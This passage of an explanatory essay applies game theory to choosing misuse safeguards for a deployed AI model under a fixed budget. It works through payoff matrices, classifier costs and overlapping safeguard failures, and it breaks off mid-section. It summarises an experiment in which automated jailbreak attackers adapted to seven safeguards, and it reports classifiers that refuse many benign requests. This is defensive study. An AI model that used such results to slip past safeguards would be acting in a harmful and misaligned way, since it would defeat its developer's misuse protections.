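# Choosing misuse safeguards for a deployed AI model on a limited budget with a zero-sum game

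## Misuse safeguards, attackers and zero-sum games: the background

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or deters people from using an AI model to cause harm. Developers who offer a model to the public usually run several at once. People misuse models for very different ends, from petty fraud to breaking into computer systems, and a safeguard that stops one kind of attempt may do little against another. Safeguards also require computing power and staff, and they frustrate legitimate users by slowing them down or turning them away. A developer with a fixed budget cannot run every safeguard at full strength, so it has to choose a portfolio, meaning a combination of safeguards deployed together, before it knows which attackers will come.

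Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, models this as a contest between a defender, who picks a portfolio of safeguards, and an attacker, who picks a way to attack. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, and mathematicians have known since the 1920s how to find each player's best choice. Léveillé and Jaskolka used zero-sum games to build a method for selecting a computer system's security controls, and a developer could in principle use it to choose model safeguards instead. Whether the developer should trust the result depends on how well a zero-sum game describes AI misuse.

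### Four kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until the model itself declines similar requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each later answer, but the training never covers every way of phrasing a request.

Filters check text without changing the model. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Both are often smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

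In monitoring, staff and software search usage records across many conversations for patterns of abuse, and the developer bans the accounts responsible. A ban often comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but monitoring can expose a project whose individual requests all look innocent.

Access controls determine who can use the model or its riskiest abilities. A developer may check a customer's identity, or limit a capability to organisations it has vetted. Everyone who wants access must go through these checks, including the great majority who mean no harm.

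The example deployment is an invented model service. Its developer has a budget of 10 units and can choose from five safeguards, which together cost more than 10.

### A game with two portfolios and two attacks

An even smaller example, again with invented numbers, can introduce the terms. Suppose a developer is comparing two portfolios that cost the same. In the filter portfolio, nearly all the money goes to input and output filters, while in the account portfolio it goes to monitoring and identity checks. An attacker can try to get a dangerous answer with a single request, or can run a campaign, splitting a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests made over several weeks.

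| | Single request | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Filter portfolio | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Account portfolio | 0.5 | 0.7 |

This is a payoff matrix. Each row is a portfolio, each column is a kind of attack, and each cell holds the portfolio's effectiveness, the share of attempts at that attack it stops, from 0 to 1. One minus the effectiveness is the miss rate, the share that gets through. The defender's payoff is the effectiveness and the attacker's is the miss rate, so the defender wants the number in each cell to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. The two payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing either player's preferences.

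A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the best result against a given choice by the other player. If the defender picks the filter portfolio, the attacker's best reply is a campaign, which the filters stop only 30% of the time. The defender's best reply to a campaign is the account portfolio. The attacker's best reply to the account portfolio is a single request, and the defender's best reply to a single request is the filter portfolio. These best replies form a cycle, so in every cell at least one player would do better by switching.

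Some matrices do have such a cell, called a saddle point, which holds the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column. If the account portfolio's figure against single requests were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the bottom right cell would be a saddle point. The attacker would prefer a campaign whatever the defender did, so the defender would choose the account portfolio, and the result would be 0.7.

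A pure strategy is a definite choice of one row. In the original matrix, the filter portfolio's worst result is 0.3 and the account portfolio's is 0.5, so a cautious defender chooses the account portfolio, which guarantees only 0.5. This is the maximin choice, the row with the best worst-case result.

A mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities, does better. Suppose the defender uses the filter portfolio with probability p and the account measures otherwise. Average effectiveness is then 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) against a single request and 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) against a campaign. Both equal 0.6 when p is one quarter. At any other p, one of them falls below 0.6, and the attacker would choose that attack. The maximin mixed strategy is therefore to use filters a quarter of the time and account measures the rest, which guarantees an average effectiveness of 0.6. The attacker can hold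 either portfolio to 0.6 by splitting evenly between the two attacks. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing alone.

The defender gains the extra 0.1 only if the attacker doesn't know which portfolio was drawn. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker, because the defender averages 0.6 against either attack. But an attacker who learns which portfolio is running will launch a campaign against the filters and send a single request against the account measures. The defender's average then falls to a quarter of 0.3 plus three quarters of 0.5, which is 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get without randomising.

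So far the players have moved at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first, usually to a mixed strategy, and the attacker responds after observing that commitment. The order makes no difference in finite two-player zero-sum games, because the Nash, maximin and Stackelberg solutions coincide (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*).

Outside zero-sum games, a player can gain a good deal by publicly committing to a strategy before the other player moves. An and Tambe give an example in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. The leader has two options, one of which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader takes the better option and gets 3. If the leader publicly commits to the worse option, the follower responds differently and the leader gets 4. Publicly committing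 to a fair coin toss between the two options yields 4.5. The best mix plays the better option two thirds of the time and yields about 4.67, provided that the follower, who is then indifferent, breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Researchers call a solution with this tie-breaking assumption a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and most work on security uses it.

### Security games in the field

A security game is a model in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker picks one to hit. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, sets out the standard version, in which the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender has covered it. Its worked example has four targets and two guards. For the four targets in order, the attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10 if the target is uncovered and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5 if it is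 covered. The defender's best plan covers them with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66, which makes the attacker's expected gain zero at every target. At the fourth, for instance, a two-in-three chance of losing 5 cancels a one-in-three chance of gaining 10. Shifting protection towards any one target would give the attacker a positive expected gain at another.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this kind of reasoning in August 2007. They had too few officers and dogs to watch every road and terminal, and their old routine was easy to learn. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), they had kept one road checkpoint in place all day and rotated through the roads in a fixed sequence. The new software, ARMOR, solves a Stackelberg game against several types of attacker and then draws the day's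 schedule at random, with more weight on the more valuable targets. The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar system, IRIS, for international flights in October 2009, and the Coast Guard began using PROTECT for its patrols of the port of Boston in April 2011. Korzhyk and colleagues describe the deployed games as not zero-sum, although PROTECT's designers modeled the Boston patrols as a zero-sum game.

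The University of Southern California centre known as CREATE later estimated what the three systems were worth. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give these figures in 2017 dollars:

| System | User | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | 28 |
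| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | $1.75 million | $530 million | 304 |
| PROTECT | Coast Guard | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | 51 |

The ratios are very high partly because the costs include the research and the software but not the guards. CREATE had also developed ARMOR and PROTECT itself. Its analysts found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 homeland security projects they examined, and Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, notes that the Coast Guard staff's selection of projects was not representative. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) also gives a wide range for the combined net value of ten projects, including ARMOR and PROTECT, from $54 million to $877 million.

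*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to use security games for AI safety, credits past deployments with saving the US government over $100 million. ARMOR's estimated benefit is indeed mostly a saving. Maya's breakdown values the system at about $3.2 million a year, roughly 95% of it in wages, because the analysts estimated that two teams with ARMOR could do the work of four without it at the same level of risk. The rest comes from drug and weapon seizures, and the estimate does not count prevented attacks. The halving of staff is hard to reconcile with the account by Taylor and colleagues, in which the airport went from one checkpoint to several after its security budget rose. The saving is probably best understood as a comparison with what the same protection would otherwise have cost.

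IRIS has the largest figure in the table and perhaps the weakest evidence. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, report large net benefits for both the airport patrols and the air marshals, but also large uncertainty about how much either reduced risk. The air marshals, who cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015, exist mainly to deter attacks. Yet *Aviation Security* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no information on whether they did. TSA later studied how attackers change their plans in response to visible security, and GAO closed its recommendation on that basis.

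Better audits could not fully close this gap. Taylor and colleagues observe that measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that security prevented. Switching a system on and off on alternate days would be impractical and possibly unethical, so researchers have relied on indirect tests. In calculations with the airport's own model, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule did better than six that the police placed uniformly at random, but the calculations assume that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond optimally. Laboratory subjects who played the attacker for money also did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against uniform ones, whether or not they could observe the defence beforehand. In Boston, a Coast Guard team of mock attackers judged deterrence stronger after PROTECT arrived than before, but this evidence is only their informed opinion.

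The closest thing to a controlled field trial tested patrols against fare dodgers on the Los Angeles Metro. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of officers game-based schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on 10, without telling them which was which. Officers could request a new schedule whenever they thought the current instruction was a waste of time. They did so eight times under the random schedules and never under the game-based ones. Delle Fave and colleagues add that 21 days gave riders too little time to learn the pattern. The trial therefore tested the maximin guarantee, which holds whether or not riders observe the patrols, and leaves open how people behave once they have studied them.

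### Six conditions

The case for randomised patrols is therefore reasonable, but the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from settings that suit the mathematics unusually well. The method carries over to AI misuse only if six conditions hold, at least approximately. The following sections examine each one.

1. The defender has a finite, priced menu of defences. The airport police could count their dogs and their roads. A developer has to list its safeguards, cost each one, and know which of them work together.

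2. The defender knows the payoffs. In ARMOR they came from interviews with experts, and Taylor and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes in payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the best schedule. Their own check was reassuring as far as it went: when they made successful attacks four times as costly to the defender, the schedules hardly moved.

3. The attacker types are known and stable. An attacker type is a class of attacker with its own aims, skills and available attacks. ARMOR gives each type a probability. A simpler method may use an attacker profile, the defender's fixed guess about what the attacker will target, in order of priority. Either way, the attackers who turn up must resemble the ones in the model.

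4. The defender chooses at random, and the attacker cannot draw again. An and Tambe describe airport and port protection as single-shot games, in which one attack ends play. Somebody who drives into a checkpoint does not get to try another road an hour later.

5. The players' interests are opposed, or the payoffs amount to the same thing. The attacker's gain may be a rescaled copy of the defender's loss, for example, since rescaling changes nobody's choices. Where the two come apart, the maximin portfolio still guarantees its minimum to the defender, but it may no longer be the best choice against an attacker who pursues something else.

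6. There are only two players. The matrix has no place for legitimate users who suffer false refusals, or for a rival developer whose model the attacker could use instead.

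## Which combinations of safeguards are possible

A developer can only choose among portfolios of safeguards that it could run. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2024) presents a method whose first half finds these portfolios. The method is meant for analysts who protect ordinary computer systems by choosing safeguards, which their field calls security controls, from official catalogues. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2026) applies the same steps to a much larger system with the help of software.

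The analyst first lists atomic controls, the smallest ones that the catalogue offers separately, and keeps those that would help against at least one known threat. Some are mandatory because a regulation or the organisation requires them, and the rest are optional. The analyst then gives each control a cost, in dollars or abstract units of effort, and rates how well it works. The analyst uses the ratings only later, to score the possible portfolios. Finally, the analyst records dependencies, where one control works only if another is also present.

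Léveillé and Jaskolka write all this down in a small algebra with two operations. a ⊕ b means a choice between a and b, and a ⊙ b means both together. The symbol 1 stands for the combination with no controls, and 0 for an impossible combination. An optional control c is therefore written c ⊕ 1, meaning "c or nothing". Brackets multiply out as in school algebra, so a ⊙ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊙ b) ⊕ (a ⊙ c). An analyst can write the whole menu of controls as one product and expand it, and each term is then one combination. Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, a ⊕ a = a, because offering the same option twice adds nothing.

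The arrow a → b means that safeguard a requires safeguard b, so the analyst deletes every combination that contains a but not b. The combination of a and b, written a ⊙ b, has Cost(a ⊙ b) = Cost(a) + Cost(b), and the empty combination costs nothing. A remaining combination p is a feasible portfolio if Cost(p) ≤ B, where B is the budget. The feasible portfolios become the rows of the payoff matrix.

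Léveillé and Jaskolka work through an invented case called Firebird, a financial system for the Canadian government. It has four controls:

- Input validation checks what users type. It costs 5 and is mandatory.
- Access enforcement keeps users out of features they have no permission to use. It costs 6.
- Flow enforcement controls where data can travel. It costs 4.
- Least privilege gives each user only the permissions their job needs. It costs 3.

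Access enforcement requires least privilege. Three optional controls give eight combinations, and two of these contain access enforcement without least privilege. Six remain:

| Controls added to input validation | Cost | Within the budget of 15? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| Flow enforcement | 9 | Yes |
| Least privilege | 8 | Yes |
| Access enforcement, least privilege | 14 | Yes |
| Flow enforcement, least privilege | 12 | Yes |
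| All three | 18 | No |

### When the list is too long to write out

A developer can work through the combinations of four controls without algebra, but each additional optional control doubles the number of combinations. Ravenclaw, the invented system in the 2026 paper, is a military network of sensors and drones with 8 mandatory controls and 39 optional ones. All 47 would cost $1.96 million, but the budget is $950,000, and the mandatory controls use $270,000 of it.

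The optional controls give 2^39 combinations, or about 550 billion. Léveillé and Jaskolka state 17 dependencies, but ten of them rule out no combinations because the control they require is already mandatory. The other seven reduce the number to about 91 billion.

Finding the best combination within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit chooses the most valuable items to carry. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller budgets, often works well on knapsack problems. Uuganbayar, Yautsiukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Optimisation of cyber insurance coverage with selection of cost effective security controls*, point out that dynamic programming doesn't apply directly when the goal is to reduce overall risk. They adapt it by treating the risk from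 each threat as a separate objective.

Léveillé and Jaskolka's own tool, CSAT, first selects promising candidates, so it never lists every combination. It solved one Ravenclaw scenario in 10.659 seconds. Another took 16 minutes and 44 seconds and covered eight versions of the ratings because the analyst was unsure of some ratings. With 50 optional controls and a typical mix of costs and ratings, CSAT needed about an hour, which they give as its upper limit.

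Fifty safeguards are only about a sixth of the Canadian government's catalogue, but probably more than an AI developer needs. Twenty safeguards that are either on or off give about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check one by one. For AI misuse, getting the costs and dependencies right is harder than searching the combinations.

### The example deployment

Here are the five safeguards in the example deployment, with invented costs. The budget is 10.

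| Safeguard | Cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2 | Mandatory |
| Filter | 4 | None |
| Account logging | 1 | None |
| Monitoring with bans | 4 | Requires logging |
| Verified access | 3 | Requires logging |

Account logging stores each request together with the account that made it. Monitoring requires logging because staff need these records to find a campaign and identify the accounts to ban. Verified access requires it because the developer could not otherwise notice that somebody had stolen a verified customer's login.

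With the initials T, F, L, M and V for the five safeguards, the menu is T ⊙ (F ⊕ 1) ⊙ (L ⊕ 1) ⊙ (M ⊕ 1) ⊙ (V ⊕ 1), where M → L and V → L. It expands to 16 combinations. Six of them include monitoring or verified access without logging, which leaves ten:

| Portfolio | Safeguards added to refusal training | Cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Filter | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Logging | 3 | Yes |
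| 4 | Filter, logging | 7 | Yes |
| 5 | Logging, monitoring | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | Logging, verified access | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | Filter, logging, verified access | 10 | Yes |
| 8 | Logging, monitoring, verified access | 10 | Yes |
| 9 | Filter, logging, monitoring | 11 | No |
| 10 | All four | 14 | No |

The developer can afford the filter or monitoring, but not both. Each of portfolios 1 to 6 is contained in portfolio 7 or portfolio 8, so if adding a safeguard never makes protection worse, the developer only needs to compare those two.

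### Dependencies between real safeguards

Real developers face similar dependencies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and protects it with safety training, access controls, offline monitoring and classifiers, which are filters built from smaller AI models. With that release, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers who had used earlier models with no retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that stolen customer logins are also hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

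Developers can sometimes meet a dependency in another way or have someone else pay for it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account and pay the cloud provider for the storage. Monitoring still requires logs, but the developer doesn't pay for that storage. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system meant to detect misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. If it works, monitoring will require either logs or a system of this kind. In Léveillé and Jaskolka's notation, this is M → (L ⊕ S), where S is the alternative system.

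Other dependencies are partial. Banning accounts still helps without verified access, but it helps less, because a banned user whose identity was never checked may open another account. An arrow can't represent a partial dependency, since it either deletes a combination or leaves it on the list.

A developer may also run different portfolios for different customers. For example, Anthropic lets eligible businesses use Fable 5.2 without data retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them, but its real-time classifiers still check their traffic. An analyst who listed only one portfolio for the whole service would miss this difference.

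### Filters whose costs do not add up

The additive cost rule fits AI safeguards less well. Léveillé and Jaskolka concede that some controls may cost less together than separately. They think this is unlikely unless outside vendors supply the controls, and note that an analyst could then use a different cost function. If two safeguards need the same component, the analyst can list it as a separate item, as with logging in the example deployment, so that its cost is counted only once. Filters are harder to handle because adding one can make the whole system cheaper.

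*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Anthropic's researchers in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap classifier costs s per exchange, the expensive one costs c, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is s + fc, not s + c. In one version, s was about a third of c and f was about 10%, so the pair should cost about 0.43c. That is less than the expensive classifier would cost alone, whereas the additive rule gives 1.33c.

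Screening saved somewhat less in practice. The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less than the researchers' previous classifier, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second stage, so the screening and any other changes account for a factor of about 1.8. The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activations that costs almost nothing, and sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Only someone with access to those activations can run a probe, and a company that rents another developer's model usually lacks that access.

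Screening can change which portfolios are feasible. Suppose the filter in the example deployment is an expensive classifier, and a screen costing 1 would pass only a tenth of the traffic to it. Under the additive rule, the two cost 5 together, which raises the cost of portfolio 9 from 11 to 12. In fact they would cost 1.4, so portfolio 9 would cost 8.4 and fit the budget. An analyst can correct the list by entering the screened filter as a single item, as an alternative to the unscreened one.

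### Measured costs and false refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs, all of which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
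| Cheap classifier screening for an expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe screening for a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first generation of these filters added 23.7% to the model's computing. The newest version adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing.

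Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% is 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the table above, the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the fall is closer to a third, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system ran in the background on real traffic, and it counts every query the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful.

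Filters on stronger models have burdened users more. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, and when one is triggered, the system sends the request to a weaker model and tells the user. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, and some of the fallbacks were surely justified. But Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably benign. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as a "safety margin", which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

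The burden also depends on the users. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards were active. Such a filter would do far more damage to a service for biologists than to a service for accountants. It might also cost the biologists' service more to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and each flag sends an exchange to the expensive second stage.

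Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic still expects them to trigger more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

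Developers can adjust a filter's strictness, so "filter" covers several items that burden users to different degrees. An analyst can represent this in the algebra by replacing F ⊕ 1 with a choice among a strict filter, a lenient filter and no filter. In the example deployment, this would raise the number of combinations that respect the dependencies from 10 to 15.

### One budget for several kinds of cost

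Safeguards also take staff and time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted more false refusals and launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, which it refined afterwards.

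Léveillé and Jaskolka allow any unit of cost as long as the analyst uses it consistently. To combine staff, computing and delay in one number, a developer has to decide how much computing is worth a month of an engineer's time. A single budget then treats the two as interchangeable, but they rarely are shortly before a launch, because spare computing can't replace trained staff. It is safer to set a separate limit for each resource and delete any portfolio that exceeds one of them. Suppose that monitoring and verified access each need three staff and the developer has five. Portfolio 8, which includes both, is then impossible, even though its total cost of 10 is within the budget.

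The costs also arise at different times. Refusal training is mostly a one-time cost, while the cost of a filter grows with the number of answers and the cost of monitoring grows with the number of suspicious accounts. A budget of 10 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the period and the amount of traffic it covers.

The budget rule also gives no credit for unspent money. Uuganbayar and colleagues object that a knapsack formulation uses as much of the budget as it can, even on controls that cost more than the harm they prevent. CSAT picks the cheaper of two equally effective combinations, but it would still choose a much more expensive one for a tiny improvement. Léveillé and Jaskolka recommend repeating the exercise with different budgets, which at least shows a developer what each increase would add. In the example deployment, one more unit of budget would make portfolio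 9 feasible, so the developer could run the filter and monitoring together.

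## Scoring a combination of safeguards

To fill in the payoff matrix, an analyst needs to know how well each feasible portfolio works against each kind of attack, but nobody will have tested most of them. Léveillé and Jaskolka therefore ask the analyst to rate only the individual controls, and use a formula to combine the ratings into a score for each portfolio.

In their matrices, a column is a security objective for one part of the system, such as keeping the database confidential. The analyst rates each control in each column as None, Low, Medium, High or Very High, which count as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. No rating counts as 1, because Léveillé and Jaskolka think it unrealistic for a single control to give full protection. The effectiveness of two controls together is

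Eff(a ⊙ b) = 1 − (1 − Eff(a))(1 − Eff(b)).

For a longer list of controls, the analyst multiplies all the miss rates and subtracts the result from one. The formula is modelled on a risk-reduction method from NASA. In the Firebird example, input validation, flow enforcement and least privilege score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 for the confidentiality of the database. Their miss rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.05, so together the controls score 0.95.

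### The example deployment's matrix

Suppose two attacker types threaten the example deployment. The novice has little skill and mostly sends single requests. The criminal group is skilled and spreads its work over many ordinary-looking requests. The developer gives its safeguards these invented scores:

| Safeguard | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Filter | 0.8 | 0.2 |
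| Account logging | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring with bans | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Verified access | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Logging scores 0 because records stop nobody until someone uses them. The formula then gives the payoff matrix:

| Portfolio | Safeguards added to refusal training | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Filter | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Logging | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Filter, logging | 0.90 | 0.36 |
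| 5 | Logging, monitoring | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 6 | Logging, verified access | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Filter, logging, verified access | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 8 | Logging, monitoring, verified access | 0.80 | 0.92 |

For portfolio 7 against the novice, for instance, the miss rates are 0.5, 0.2, 1 and 0.5. They multiply to 0.05, which leaves 0.95.

The scores confirm that only portfolios 7 and 8 are worth considering. Portfolio 7, called the filter portfolio from here on, is better against the novice, and portfolio 8, the monitoring portfolio, is better against the criminal group. Portfolio 9, which has both the filter and monitoring but is one unit over budget, would score 0.92 against the novice and 0.87 against the criminal group.

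### Are the scores probabilities?

The formula Léveillé and Jaskolka use treats effectiveness scores as probabilities. If a and b are the chances that each of two controls stops an attack, and the two events are independent, then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) is the chance that at least one control stops it. Yet they criticise other methods for relying on the probability that a control works or an attack succeeds, which they say analysts rarely know, and they present their own method as more practical because it doesn't need these probabilities. Their method does spare the analyst from estimating how often each attack will occur, since the attacker profile takes the place of that estimate.

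If the scores are only a ranking, in which High is better than Medium by some unspecified amount, the formula doesn't work. With Medium at 0.5, two Medium controls score 0.75 together, which is less than one High control at 0.8. With Medium at 0.6, they would score 0.84 and beat the High control. The ranking is the same, but the recommendation changes, so the exact numbers matter. Léveillé and Jaskolka adapted theirs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard that rates the severity of software flaws and doesn't measure how often a control stops an attack.

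One could also read a score as the share of the remaining risk that a control removes. This avoids the word "probability" but still assumes independence, because the control has to remove the same share whatever the other controls have already stopped.

Multiplication can also produce scores that imply much more certainty than the rough ratings behind them support. In the Ravenclaw example, one combination scores 0.99999 for sensor integrity, although none of its fourteen relevant controls is rated above 0.9. Taken literally, that score means one attack in 100,000 would succeed, but the ratings are one analyst's judgements on a five-step scale.

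Their software can solve the game for several versions of the ratings, which allows for some doubt about them. In one Ravenclaw scenario, the recommended control changed when the analyst rated audit generation Medium instead of High. But every version multiplies the miss rates, so comparing versions doesn't test the independence assumption.

### When safeguards miss the same attacks

Two safeguards can fail together more often than the product of their miss rates suggests. If they face the same attempts and have miss rates p1 and p2, the share of attempts that gets past both is exactly

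p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the safeguards tend to miss the same attempts. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, in which ρ is the joint miss rate minus p1p2, divided by the product of the two misses' standard deviations.

Refusal training and the filter have miss rates of 0.5 and 0.2 against the novice. If they fail independently, both miss 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of attempts. If their failures have correlation ρ = 0.4, the joint miss rate rises by 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 to 0.18, and the pair's effectiveness falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The filter alone scores 0.80, so adding refusal training improves effectiveness by 0.02 instead of 0.10.

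An analyst can't always use the same ρ for every pair, because the highest possible ρ differs between pairs. The number of attempts that two safeguards both miss can't exceed the number that the better one misses, which limits ρ to 0.5 in this case. For refusal training and monitoring against the criminal group, the limit is 0.25. With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same attempt.

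It is easier to calculate the worst case, in which the best safeguard's misses are also misses for all the others. The portfolio is then only as good as its best member:

| Portfolio | Assumption | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Independent misses | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Filter | Complete overlap | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Monitoring | Independent misses | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Monitoring | Complete overlap | 0.50 | 0.80 |

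Overlap also affects value for money. If the safeguards overlap completely, verified access adds nothing to the monitoring portfolio, so portfolio 5 would do equally well at a cost of 7 instead of 10.

Two safeguards can miss many of the same attacks even if they work in unrelated ways, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and each safeguard misses 10% of easy attacks and 90% of hard ones, independently of the other within each group. Each misses half of all attacks, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 25%. In fact both miss 41%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.64. The analyst could fix this by giving easy and hard attacks separate columns, if someone can tell them apart in advance.

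Safeguards also overlap when they depend on the same component. In the example deployment, monitoring and verified access both depend on logging, so both stop working when it is down. If logging is down a tenth of the time, the monitoring portfolio's average score against the criminal group falls from 0.92 to about 0.85.

### Seven safeguards tested together

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured overlap between safeguards on two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Most of their results are for Vicuna, which they chose because it has weak resistance to attacks. Safeguards have to fail fairly often before anyone can measure whether they fail together.

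The experiment used 100 harmful requests and seven safeguards. A guard model, which is a separate AI model, classifies requests and answers. Two probes read the protected model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A likelihood filter looks for improbable text, and an anomaly statistic looks for odd strings of characters. A priming prompt encourages the model to refuse. A perturbation safeguard slightly alters several copies of the request, compares the model's answers and follows the majority.

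Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- how far the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker targets each one separately
- how often two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula for correlated failures needs
- how often an attacker gets through the whole assembled stack, which is what a developer most wants to know

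None of them can be worked out from the others.

An automated attacker that adapted to each safeguard made 300 attempts per safeguard, three for each request. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a second kind of automated attacker. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that succeeded:

| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
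| Perturbation safeguard | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Anomaly statistic | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The guard model stopped nearly everything the first attacker tried, but the second attacker did almost as well against it as against the unprotected model. The priming prompt was useless against the first attacker but was the best safeguard against the second. The second attacker tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the first, which may explain why it usually did worse, but not why it did better against the guard model. Attackers were also allowed more search when they faced a safeguard than when they faced the unprotected model, so the table may understate how well some safeguards work.

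A payoff matrix can represent this reversal by giving each attacker its own column. But a developer who had tested only the first attacker would have had no reason to add the second column, and would have scored the guard model at nearly 1.

#### How much the failures overlapped

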